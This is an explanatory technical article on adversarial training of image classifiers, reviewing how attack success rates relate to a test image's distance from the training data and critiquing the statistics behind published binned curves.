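# Attack success rate and distance to the training data in adversarially trained image classifiers

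## Adversarial training and robustness on unseen images

Adversarial training helps an image classifier withstand small, deliberate changes to its input by training it on images altered in this way. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Networks that classify ordinary images well often fail when someone alters the pixels slightly to cause an error, even when a person sees no difference. An adversarially trained network resists these attacks well on the images it was trained on but, for some kinds of data, much less well on new images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They measured how far each new image lay from the training images and found that attacks succeeded more often on the distant ones. They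 took this as evidence that adversarial training fails far from its training data.

Their experiments, like most others on the subject, use public collections of small labelled images. Each collection has a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which the experimenters hold back to measure how well the network classifies unseen images.

- MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes.
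- Fashion-MNIST, which *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced as a direct replacement for MNIST, has the same size and format but shows clothing and other fashion products.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky made with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) in ten classes of animals and vehicles.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

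The network receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one brightness value per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. The image's correct class is y. An attacker adds a perturbation, δ, which is a second list of the same length. If δ stays within an agreed limit, called the perturbation budget ε, and the network assigns x + δ to a class other than y, then x + δ is an adversarial example. A limit is necessary because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out.

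A budget presupposes a way to measure the size of δ. Two measures are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and a limit on it allows either a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

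These budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3), and a shift of 8/255 in every one of them has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and ε. The experiments on distance mostly use ℓ∞, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

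Researchers pick ε small enough that the image's true class should stay the same, but neither norm closely matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but acknowledged that no distance measure captures perceived similarity perfectly. Croce and colleagues call robustness to perturbations bounded by these norms a necessary but insufficient form of robustness.

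### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most while the weights are held fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. E stands for an average over images. Mądry and colleagues define it over the whole distribution from which the images come, but nobody has access to that distribution, so in practice the average includes only the images in the training set.

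Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation in small moves. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and seven moves of size 2. One training step with these settings goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget. A pixel value of 100 may start anywhere from 92 to 108; suppose it starts at 103.
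2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign indicates, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move every value by 2 in the direction of increase, so that 103 becomes, say, 105.
3. Put any value that has left its permitted range back at the nearest edge. This is the projection. Two more upward moves would take the example pixel to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108.
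4. After seven moves, feed the perturbed image to the network together with its original, correct label, and change the weights slightly so as to lower the loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the update rule, where α is the size of a move and Π is the projection:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

In practice, the computer does this for a batch of images at once. By the time the same image is used again, the weights have changed, so the procedure computes a new perturbation.

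Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, but the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Typical neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the evidence that the method works is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD.

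Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack used in training. When the same group trained networks at large perturbation budgets with a single-step attack, which needs less computation than PGD, the networks learned to withstand that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Robustness also depends on network size. A small network that could learn to classify unperturbed images assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

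The main alternative to PGD for testing a trained network is the Carlini-Wagner attack. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a second term, which stays positive until a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Its ℓ∞ version penalizes every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold after each round.

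### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, A, is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, S, is the share of those correctly classified images for which an attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. Robust accuracy, R, is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under attack.

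Suppose the test set has N images. The network classifies A·N of them correctly, and the attacker goes after only these. The attack succeeds on S·A·N of them, which leaves A·N − S·A·N. The images that the network got wrong to begin with count as failures without any attack, because a perturbation of zero is within every budget. Dividing what is left by N gives

R = A(1 − S).

For the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, A was 98.2% and S was 9.7%. At these rates, the network would classify 9,820 of 10,000 test images correctly. The attack would succeed on about 953 of these, leaving about 8,867 still classified correctly, so R is 88.7%. The last column below gives R for all three of their networks, calculated the same way.

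| Dataset | ε | A | S | R = A(1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.0% | 37.9% | 54.0% |

S and R can rank the same networks differently. Zhang and colleagues describe Fashion-MNIST as the dataset with the strongest defence, based on S, but its R is eight points lower than that of MNIST. This is because the Fashion-MNIST network misclassifies far more unaltered images, which S excludes. The attacker also had only a third of the budget on Fashion-MNIST that it had on MNIST. S is still the natural measure of where adversarial training fails, since the training can't protect an image that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

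Any measured S depends on the attack as well as on the network. An attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists, so the measured S is a lower bound on the true rate and the measured R is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computing R exactly is generally intractable. On MNIST, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one random start, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.3% without an attack to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty.

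That last figure is hard to reconcile with the 54.0% in the table. Zhang and colleagues used the Mądry group's publicly released CIFAR-10 model, and they report that the Carlini-Wagner attack generally finds smaller perturbations than PGD, which should have lowered R. If the two evaluations concern the same network and comparable test images, the lower number is closer to the truth, and the success rate on CIFAR-10 is nearer 48% than 38%.

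Discrepancies of this kind are one reason Croce and colleagues standardized the test. Their ranking, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Each attack is run only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and reports that robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. The Mądry group's larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

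### The robust generalization gap

All the figures so far are for test images. Robust accuracy can be very different on training images. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the gap between robustness on training images and on unseen images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, both by adversarial training with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. During training they tracked the error on perturbed training images, perturbed test images and unaltered test images. On MNIST the two errors on perturbed images stayed close, and the network ended with a robust accuracy of around 90%. On CIFAR-10 the network eventually fit its training images fully even under attack, but its robust accuracy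 on the test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower.

The CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, so it had done more than memorize its training images. With A = 87% and R = 47%, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 46%. Out of every 100 test images, the network misclassifies 13 without any attack and another 40 when they are attacked, and it classifies the remaining 47 correctly even under attack. Most of the gap therefore comes from images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked.

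The 47% matched the best published result of 2018, but by March 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, trained with additional images, had reached 66.56% with ε = 8/255. MNIST may have a small gap because of its pixel values, regardless of how far apart its images are. The images are almost purely black and white, so a network can undo most of a perturbation by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme. Schmidt and colleagues built such a rounding layer into their networks and found that MNIST then required far fewer training images for the same robustness, while CIFAR-10 showed no significant change.

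Schmidt and colleagues attributed the gap to a shortage of data, and proved for a simple statistical model that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. This explains the size of the gap but not how the failures are distributed over the test set. Out of every 100 test images, the attack succeeds on 40 and fails on 47, and the network classifies both groups correctly without the attack. Adversarial training used neither group, because it perturbed only training images. However, some test images closely resemble a training image, while others have no close match in the training set. It remains open whether the images on which the attack succeeds are the ones far from the training set.

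## How a binned attack-success curve is built and read

For each test image, Zhang and colleagues recorded its distance to the training set and whether an attack on it succeeded. They then grouped the images into bins by distance and plotted the attack success rate of each bin, producing a binned curve. If attacks succeed mainly on images far from the training data, the curve should rise as distance increases.

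### Measuring distance to the training set

The simplest measure of the distance between two images is the Euclidean length of their pixel-by-pixel difference. Zhang and colleagues rejected this measure because it is a poor guide to how different two images are. For example, moving a handwritten 7 two pixels to the right changes many pixel values, although a person sees the same 7. They thought standard methods of compressing an image to a few numbers, such as principal component analysis, were adequate for MNIST but doubted that they would suit the more varied pictures in CIFAR-10.

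They used a neural network instead. Each layer of a network turns an image into a new list of numbers. The list at a chosen inner layer is the image's embedding, written h(x), and the part of the network that computes it is the feature extractor. The distance from a test image x to the training data is then

D(x) = (1/k) · ( ‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖₂ + … + ‖h(x) − h(xₖ)‖₂ )

where x₁ to xₖ are the k training images whose embeddings lie closest to that of x. The main experiments use k = 5. If the five smallest embedding distances are 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1, then D is their average, 2.6. Labels play no part in the formula. The five nearest neighbours of a cat may all be dogs, so a small D means that an image resembles some training images, which may belong to another class.

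Zhang and colleagues also tried kernel density estimation, which centres a small bump of probability on each training embedding and adds up the heights of the bumps at the test image's embedding. A low total marks a sparsely covered region. They report that the method worked poorly because the embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but they give no figures for the comparison. The bump is usually Gaussian, so its height falls exponentially with the squared distance from its centre. In so many dimensions, a modest difference in distance can therefore change the estimated density by an enormous factor, while an average of five distances changes much less.

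The choice of layer determines which similarities the distance reflects. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used the output of the first fully connected layer, which combines the local patterns extracted by the earlier convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10 they used the last average pooling layer, which averages the strength of each pattern over the positions in the image. Both layers come late in the network, so the embedding reflects how the network separates the classes. They made each plot twice, once with an adversarially trained network as the extractor and once with an ordinarily trained one. The two embeddings have different scales, so only the trends can be compared between the two plots, not the distances themselves.

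The choice of k could also matter. With k = 1, a single near-duplicate in the training set is enough to make D small. With k = 1,000, D measures how far an image is from a whole region of the training data, since CIFAR-10 has on average only 5,000 training images per class. Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurement with k = 10, 100 and 1,000 and saw similar trends each time, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. This also suggests that D mostly captures how isolated an image is in general, and that having a few very close neighbors in the training set may matter less.

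### From distances to a curve

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a feature extractor and a layer, and compute the embedding of every unaltered training and test image.
2. Compute D for each test image.
3. Set aside the test images that the network under attack misclassifies.
4. Attack each remaining image and record a success or a failure. Zhang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the ε from training as the limit.
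5. Sort the images into bins by D, and divide the number of successes in each bin by the number of attacked images in it.
6. Draw these rates as a row of bars. Below it, on the same horizontal axis, draw a histogram of the number of test images in each bin.

In step 4, they started the attack from two points, the image plus random noise and a uniformly grey image. This was a precaution against gradient masking, in which a network resists an attack only because its gradients give the attacker no useful direction.

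Step 4 also discards the size of each perturbation. The attack returns the smallest perturbation it can find for each image, but the threshold records only whether it is small enough to count as a success. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, perturbations of 0.05 and 0.29 both count as successes, while one of 0.31 counts as a failure. A binned curve can therefore stay flat even if the smallest successful perturbation shrinks steadily with distance, as long as few images cross the threshold.

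### Reading the bars with the histogram

A bar's height is a rate, so it doesn't show how many successful attacks the bin contains. In an invented plot with two bins, the bin in the crowded middle of the histogram has 600 attacked images and 180 successes, a rate of 30%. The bin at the far right has 12 attacked images and 9 successes, a rate of 75%. The right-hand bar is two and a half times as high, but 180 of the 189 successes, or 95%, come from the middle bin.

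The overall attack success rate is the average of the bar heights, weighted by the number of attacked images in each bin:

S = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the number of attacked images in bin i, and sᵢ is the success rate in that bin. For the two invented bins, S is 189/612, or 30.9%. Without the distant bin, it would be 30.0%. So a steep rise at the right-hand end of the curve can be real and still account for very little of a network's total failure rate.

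If the leftmost bar is high, attacks often succeed even on the test images closest to the training data, and distance can't explain those failures.

The histogram only approximates the number of images used to compute each bar. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the distribution of distances in the test set, which includes misclassified images, while the bars use only correctly classified ones. If a network misclassifies distant images more often, the right-hand bars are based on even fewer images than the histogram shows.

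### How certain each bar is

The 12 images in the distant bin are a small sample of all the images that could have fallen there, and another 12 might well have given a different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method for computing a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook interval for a rate p̂ measured on n images is

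p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The textbook confidence interval for a success rate is unreliable for small bins. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 12 observations and a true rate of 50%, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 85.4% of the time. A larger sample doesn't always help, since the figure is 95.1% with 17 observations but 91.9% with 40. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated tests of language models, where 95% textbook intervals from 100 observations contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

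Both groups recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = ( p̂ + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

For 9 successes in 12 images, z²/n is 0.320. The centre is (0.75 + 0.160)/1.320, or 0.689, and the half-width is 0.222, so the interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The centre is below the measured 75% because the formula shifts it towards 50% when the sample is small. For 180 successes in 600 images, the shift is negligible and the interval runs from about 26% to 34%.

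| Successes / attacked images | Rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 600 | 30% | 26% to 34% | 26% to 34% |
| 9 / 12 | 75% | 51% to 99% | 47% to 91% |
| 12 / 12 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% |

The textbook formula fails worst in the last row. When every attack in a bin succeeds, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though twelve images are too few to determine the rate exactly. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, but falls to 89% for 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. A sparse bin in which nearly every attack succeeds is close to that case.

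The evidence that adversarial training fails far from the training data comes from the right-hand bars, which are also the least certain because few test images lie that far out. In the invented plot, the intervals for the two bins don't overlap, so the twelve images in the last bin are enough to show that its rate is higher than the middle bin's, but not how much higher. If the bin just before the last had 18 successes in 40 images, its rate would be 45%, with an interval from 31% to 60%. This overlaps heavily with the interval for the last bin, so the shape of the curve at its far end would be unclear. An interval of about ten percentage points either side of a 50% rate requires nearly a hundred images.

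These intervals account only for the randomness in which images landed in the test set. A second network trained the same way from different random starting weights would probably fail on somewhat different images, and measuring that variation requires more than one network. In a plot with twenty bars, an average of one 95% interval will also miss the true rate.

### A clean trend with weak prediction

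Even when the height of every bar is known exactly, a smooth rise shows little about how well distance predicts the outcome for a single image. Suppose we sort 5,000 attacked images by distance into five bins of 1,000, and the attack success rates are 28%, 33%, 38%, 43% and 48%. The rates rise by five percentage points per bin, so the correlation between bin number and success rate is 1, the highest possible value.

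The correlation across the 5,000 individual images is much lower. Give each image its bin number, from 1 to 5, and an outcome of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of the bin number is 2. Since the success rate rises by 0.05 per bin, the covariance of bin number and outcome is 0.05 × 2, or 0.10. The overall success rate is 38%, so the standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.38 × 0.62), or 0.485. The correlation is therefore

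r = 0.10 / (√2 × 0.485) ≈ 0.15

Squaring r gives about 2%, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line fit on bin number accounts for. Knowing an image's distance also doesn't improve a guess about whether the attack will succeed. The attack fails more often than it succeeds in all five bins, so the best guess for any image is that it will fail, and that guess is right 62% of the time.

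The two correlations differ because averaging over 1,000 images removes almost all the variation between individual images. Economists call this kind of plot a "binscatter". In *On Binscatter*, Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019) stress that it shows only the average outcome at each value of the horizontal variable, and they construct four datasets with very different amounts of scatter but identical plots. When the outcome is yes or no, a reader can calculate the scatter from the rate. At a rate of 38%, the standard deviation is 0.485, close to its maximum of 0.5, but the rising bars don't show this.

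Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* is the classic demonstration that correlations across groups can differ from correlations across individuals. In the 1930 United States census, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946 across the nine census divisions, while the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 across individuals. For foreign birth and illiteracy, the correlation changed sign, from −0.619 across divisions to 0.118 across individuals. A binned curve also inflates the correlation, but it is much less likely to reverse the sign. Robinson's regions differed in many ways besides the variable of interest, whereas an experimenter forms distance bins from the distance itself.

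The trend across bins can matter even when the correlation for individual images is low. In the five-bin example, the success rate is 20 percentage points higher in the farthest fifth of the images than in the nearest fifth, which matters to anyone who wants to know where a defence is weakest. Yes-or-no outcomes also limit how high the correlation can go. If the rates in the five bins were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the correlation across individual images would still be only 0.71. The smoothness of the bars doesn't show how strong the relationship is for individual images. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation in their plots strong but give no coefficient for either the bins or the individual images.

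### Bin width and merged tails

Whoever draws the plot chooses the bin edges, and this choice affects the curve most at the right-hand end, where there are few images. For example, the last three bins of a hypothetical plot might hold the following images.

| Bin | Attacked images | Successes | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 40 | 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| Second from last | 12 | 9 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
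| Last | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4% to 62% |

If all three bars are drawn, the curve rises to 75% and then falls to 20%. If bins with fewer than ten images are left out, the curve ends on its highest bar, at 75%. Merging the three bins gives 28 successes in 57 images, so the curve ends at 49%, with an interval from 37% to 62%. All three plots are accurate, but they suggest quite different things about the most distant images. Zhang and colleagues left out some bars on the right because the bins contained too few images, but they don't state the minimum.

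Another option is to give every bin the same number of images, which Cattaneo and colleagues describe as the usual practice in economics. This makes all the bars about equally certain, but the last bin then covers a wide range of distances and mixes the remote images with many moderately distant ones. With 500 images per bin, the 12 images from the second row above would make up 2.4% of their bin. If the other 488 had a success rate of 45%, the 12 would raise the bin's rate by less than one percentage point.

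Curves drawn with wider bins generally look smoother and tend to show higher correlations. In Robinson's data, merging the 48 states into nine divisions raised the group correlation from 0.773 to 0.946, although the people were the same. Cattaneo and colleagues criticize the habit of always using 10 or 20 bins, and derive a rule that balances the detail lost in wide bins against the noise in narrow ones. A simpler check is to redraw the plot with several bin widths and see whether the conclusion still holds.

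### Fitting a curve and ranking the images

Two other summaries avoid bin edges altogether, because they use the distance and outcome of each image directly. One is logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve for the probability P that an attack succeeds on an image at distance D:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a + b·D

The quantity P/(1 − P) is the odds of success. The slope b measures how quickly the odds grow with distance, and the fit also gives a confidence interval for b. In the five-bin example, with the bin number in place of D, the odds rise from 0.39 in the first bin to 0.92 in the last, or by about 24% per bin. An experimenter can add other measurements to the equation as further terms to check whether distance still matters among images that are otherwise alike. The drawback is that the fit assumes a particular shape. If attacks rarely succeed up to a certain distance and nearly always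 succeed beyond it, a logistic curve with a gentle slope describes the data badly. Drawing the bars and the fitted curve in the same plot would show the mismatch.

The other summary is the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve is a standard plot of hits against false alarms. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image on which the attack succeeded has a larger D than a randomly chosen image on which it failed, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means that distance separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The five-bin example has a perfectly straight trend, but its AUC is only about 0.58 when the bin number stands in for distance, which is slightly better than chance.

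The AUC depends only on the order of the distances, not their scale, so it would be useful for comparing feature extractors. Raw distances from an adversarially trained extractor and an ordinarily trained one aren't comparable, but their AUCs on the same attacked images are. A higher AUC would mean that the extractor's distances better separate the images on which attacks succeed from those on which they fail.

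## What the published curves show

Zhang and colleagues published sixteen binned curves and report that attack success tends to rise with distance in all of them. The curves come from only five networks, trained on four datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German Traffic Sign). Eight of the sixteen are for a single network, the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model, with different embeddings or values of k.

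The bar heights appear only in the plots, with no table of values, error bars or confidence intervals. The last two columns below give the highest value marked on each vertical axis, which is only a rough guide to the bar heights.

| Dataset and network | ε | Overall S | Top mark, adversarially trained embedding | Top mark, ordinary embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry group | 0.3 | 9.7% | 100% | 100% |
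| Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues' own | 0.1 | 6.4% | 20% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry group | 8/255 | 37.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues' own | 8/255 | not given | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, certified network of Wong and co-authors | 8/255 | not given | 100% | 40% |

If a plot's axis is marked up to 100%, its bars could be any height, but a shorter axis puts an upper limit on them. In one Fashion-MNIST plot, the marks are 10 percentage points apart and end at 20%, so no bar reaches 30%. In the other, they are 5 points apart and end at 15%, so no bar reaches 20%.

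### MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images lie close to the training data and the networks resist attacks on most of them. A weak attack probably explains little of the MNIST result, since the robust accuracy of 88.7% is close to the roughly 88% that remained under the best attack published at the time.

Zhang and colleagues write that most successful attacks lie on the right-hand side of the distance distribution. On MNIST, the attack succeeds on fewer than 10% of images, so the tenth of images farthest from the training data could contain every success.

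On Fashion-MNIST, more than half of the successful attacks must be on images outside the farthest tenth. Every bar is below 30% in the plot with the adversarially trained embedding, so the farthest tenth can account for at most 3 of the 6.4 successes per 100 attacked images. With the ordinary embedding, every bar is below 20%, and the limit is 2. The bars missing at the right-hand end cover too few images to change these limits much. The statement about the right-hand side can still hold if it refers to, say, the farther half of the images, but then it describes a fairly gentle trend. Even at large distances, the network resists the attack on most Fashion-MNIST images.

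### CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

The attack succeeds far more often on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of robustness as test images get farther from the training data, and the overall success rate is 37.9%, so the failures can't be confined to a few remote images. If the attack succeeded on every image in the farthest tenth, those images would account for 10 of the 37.9 successes per 100 images, leaving 27.9 among the other 90, a rate of 31%. If it succeeded on every image in the farthest fifth, the rate among the rest would still be 22%. Both figures are minimums, and they would be higher if the true success rate is nearer 48%, as the Mądry group's own tests suggest.

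Zhang and colleagues also estimate that about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots, the regions that the training data hardly cover. They don't say how far from the training data a blind spot begins. Their results imply that about 46% of the test images are either misclassified without an attack or successfully attacked, and they mention elsewhere that PGD lowers the network's accuracy to below 50%. The estimate therefore looks like a count of failures rather than of distant images. If so, it can't be used as evidence that the failures occur in blind spots, because Zhang and colleagues would have assumed this when making the estimate.

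For the traffic signs, they trained their own network with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 model and the same budget of 8/255. They report that attacks succeed much more often at larger distances, as on CIFAR-10, so the trend isn't limited to one dataset. Its strength on the traffic signs is unclear because they give neither the overall success rate nor the network's accuracy.

### Other embeddings, other values of k and a certified network

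The trend appears with both the adversarially trained and the ordinary embedding, but its steepness may depend on which is used. For the certified CIFAR-10 network, the percentage axis runs to 100% with the adversarially trained embedding. With the ordinary embedding, the axis marks are 20 points apart and end at 40%, so no bar reaches 60%. If the first axis runs to 100% because one of its bars is nearly that high, the adversarially trained embedding is better at grouping that network's failures into a few bins at the far end.

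The six CIFAR-10 plots for k = 10, 100 and 1,000 are not further independent tests of the trend. They use the same attack and budget as before, so probably only the distances differ, and those change little. With the adversarially trained embedding, the marks on the distance axis run from 1.0 to 4.5 at k = 5, and from 2.0 to 5.0 at k = 1,000. Averaging over 200 times as many neighbours moves the whole range by less than its own width, as one would expect if an image's thousandth-nearest neighbour is not much farther away than its fifth. The order of the test images by distance is then likely to be similar at every k, and so are the curves.

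The certified network is a more informative check because Wong and co-authors trained it differently. Adversarial training uses perturbations that an attack finds. A certified defence calculates an upper limit on the harm that any perturbation within the budget could do, and trains the network to keep this limit low. If the limit is low enough for a given image, it proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Wong and co-authors calculate the limit by replacing the network's exact behaviour with a simpler, convex approximation that includes every output the attacker could cause.

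Zhang and colleagues describe the certified network's results as very similar to those for adversarial training, so the trend isn't a side effect of training on PGD perturbations in particular. Both methods work only on the training images, so the similar curves are consistent with the coverage hypothesis, the claim that the training protects images near the training data and fails on images far from it. They are also consistent with the simpler possibility that the distant CIFAR-10 images are hard to protect by any method.

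### How many images the bars represent

Zhang and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient for it. They also don't state how many images they attacked, but there is a clue in the success rates. The paper lists thirteen rates for MNIST to two decimal places, for the original test images and for versions with altered contrast. All thirteen, including 9.70%, 15.20%, 93.65% and 99.95%, are multiples of 0.05 percentage points.

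The thirteen rates are all multiples of 0.05%, which is one image in 2,000. This would fit an experiment with 2,000 attacked images in each condition. If all of the roughly 9,820 correctly classified images had been attacked, each rate, rounded to two decimal places, would have about a one in five chance of ending in 0 or 5, and all thirteen would do so about once in 1.2 billion times. The 45 other rates in the paper's tables of original and altered images are also multiples of 0.05%. The number 2,000 is still an inference from the arithmetic.

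A sample of 2,000 is large enough to estimate the overall rates. The Wilson interval for 194 successes in 2,000 runs from 8.5% to 11.1%. The bars at the far end are much less precise if they come from the same sample. A bin with 1% of the test set would then contain about 20 attacked images instead of nearly 100. At a measured rate of 50%, the interval for 20 images runs from 30% to 70%. Readers can't see this in the histogram because it shows percentages of the whole test set.

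### Comparing whole datasets

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether distance could explain why adversarial training works better on some datasets than on others. To get a single number for the distance between a whole training set and a whole test set, they used the Kullback-Leibler (K-L) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

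1. Compute the embedding of every training and test image.
2. Reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method that draws a map in which similar items end up near each other.
3. For each class, estimate the density of the training images and of the test images on this map by kernel density estimation. A standard formula, Scott's rule, sets the width of the bumps.
4. Calculate the divergence numerically over a box that contains all the points:

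   D_KL(train ‖ test) ≈ ∫ p_train(x) · log( p_train(x) / p_test(x) ) dx

5. Average the result over the classes.

They also calculated an average normalized distance. They rescaled each dimension of the embedding to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured the same five-neighbour distance as in the binned curves. They averaged this over the test set and divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, so that embeddings of different sizes would be comparable. On this scale, two randomly chosen images are typically about √2, or 1.41, apart.

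| Dataset | ε | K-L divergence, adversarially trained embedding | K-L divergence, ordinary embedding | Average normalized distance | S | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.4233 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.3993 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.6715 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the divergence ranks the datasets in the same order as the attack success rate. This is true for both embeddings, but three datasets have only six possible orders, so a measure unrelated to robustness would match one time in six. The second embedding adds little evidence, since it describes the same images.

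The average normalized distance, which is closer to the quantity in the binned curves, does not rank the datasets in order of attack success. MNIST is slightly nearer to its training data than Fashion-MNIST (0.3993 against 0.4233), yet attacks on it succeed more often (9.7% against 6.4%). Only CIFAR-10 ranks where the coverage hypothesis predicts. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST distances differ by only 6%, so their order may not mean much, but the paper's discussion of the table mentions only the divergence.

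The comparison also mixes three perturbation budgets. Fashion-MNIST has a smaller budget because training with a larger one significantly reduced accuracy, so a dataset on which robust training was difficult got an easier test.

The same paper reports attacks at equal budgets on the original MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images for two other defences. One is a certified defence by Wong and Kolter. The other, by Sinha and co-authors, trains against small shifts of the whole data distribution.

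| Defence | Budget for MNIST | Budget for Fashion-MNIST | S on MNIST | S on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 9.7% | 6.4% |
| Wong and Kolter | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 2.15% | 6.85% |
| Sinha and co-authors | 2 (ℓ2) | 2 (ℓ2) | 12.2% | 31.4% |

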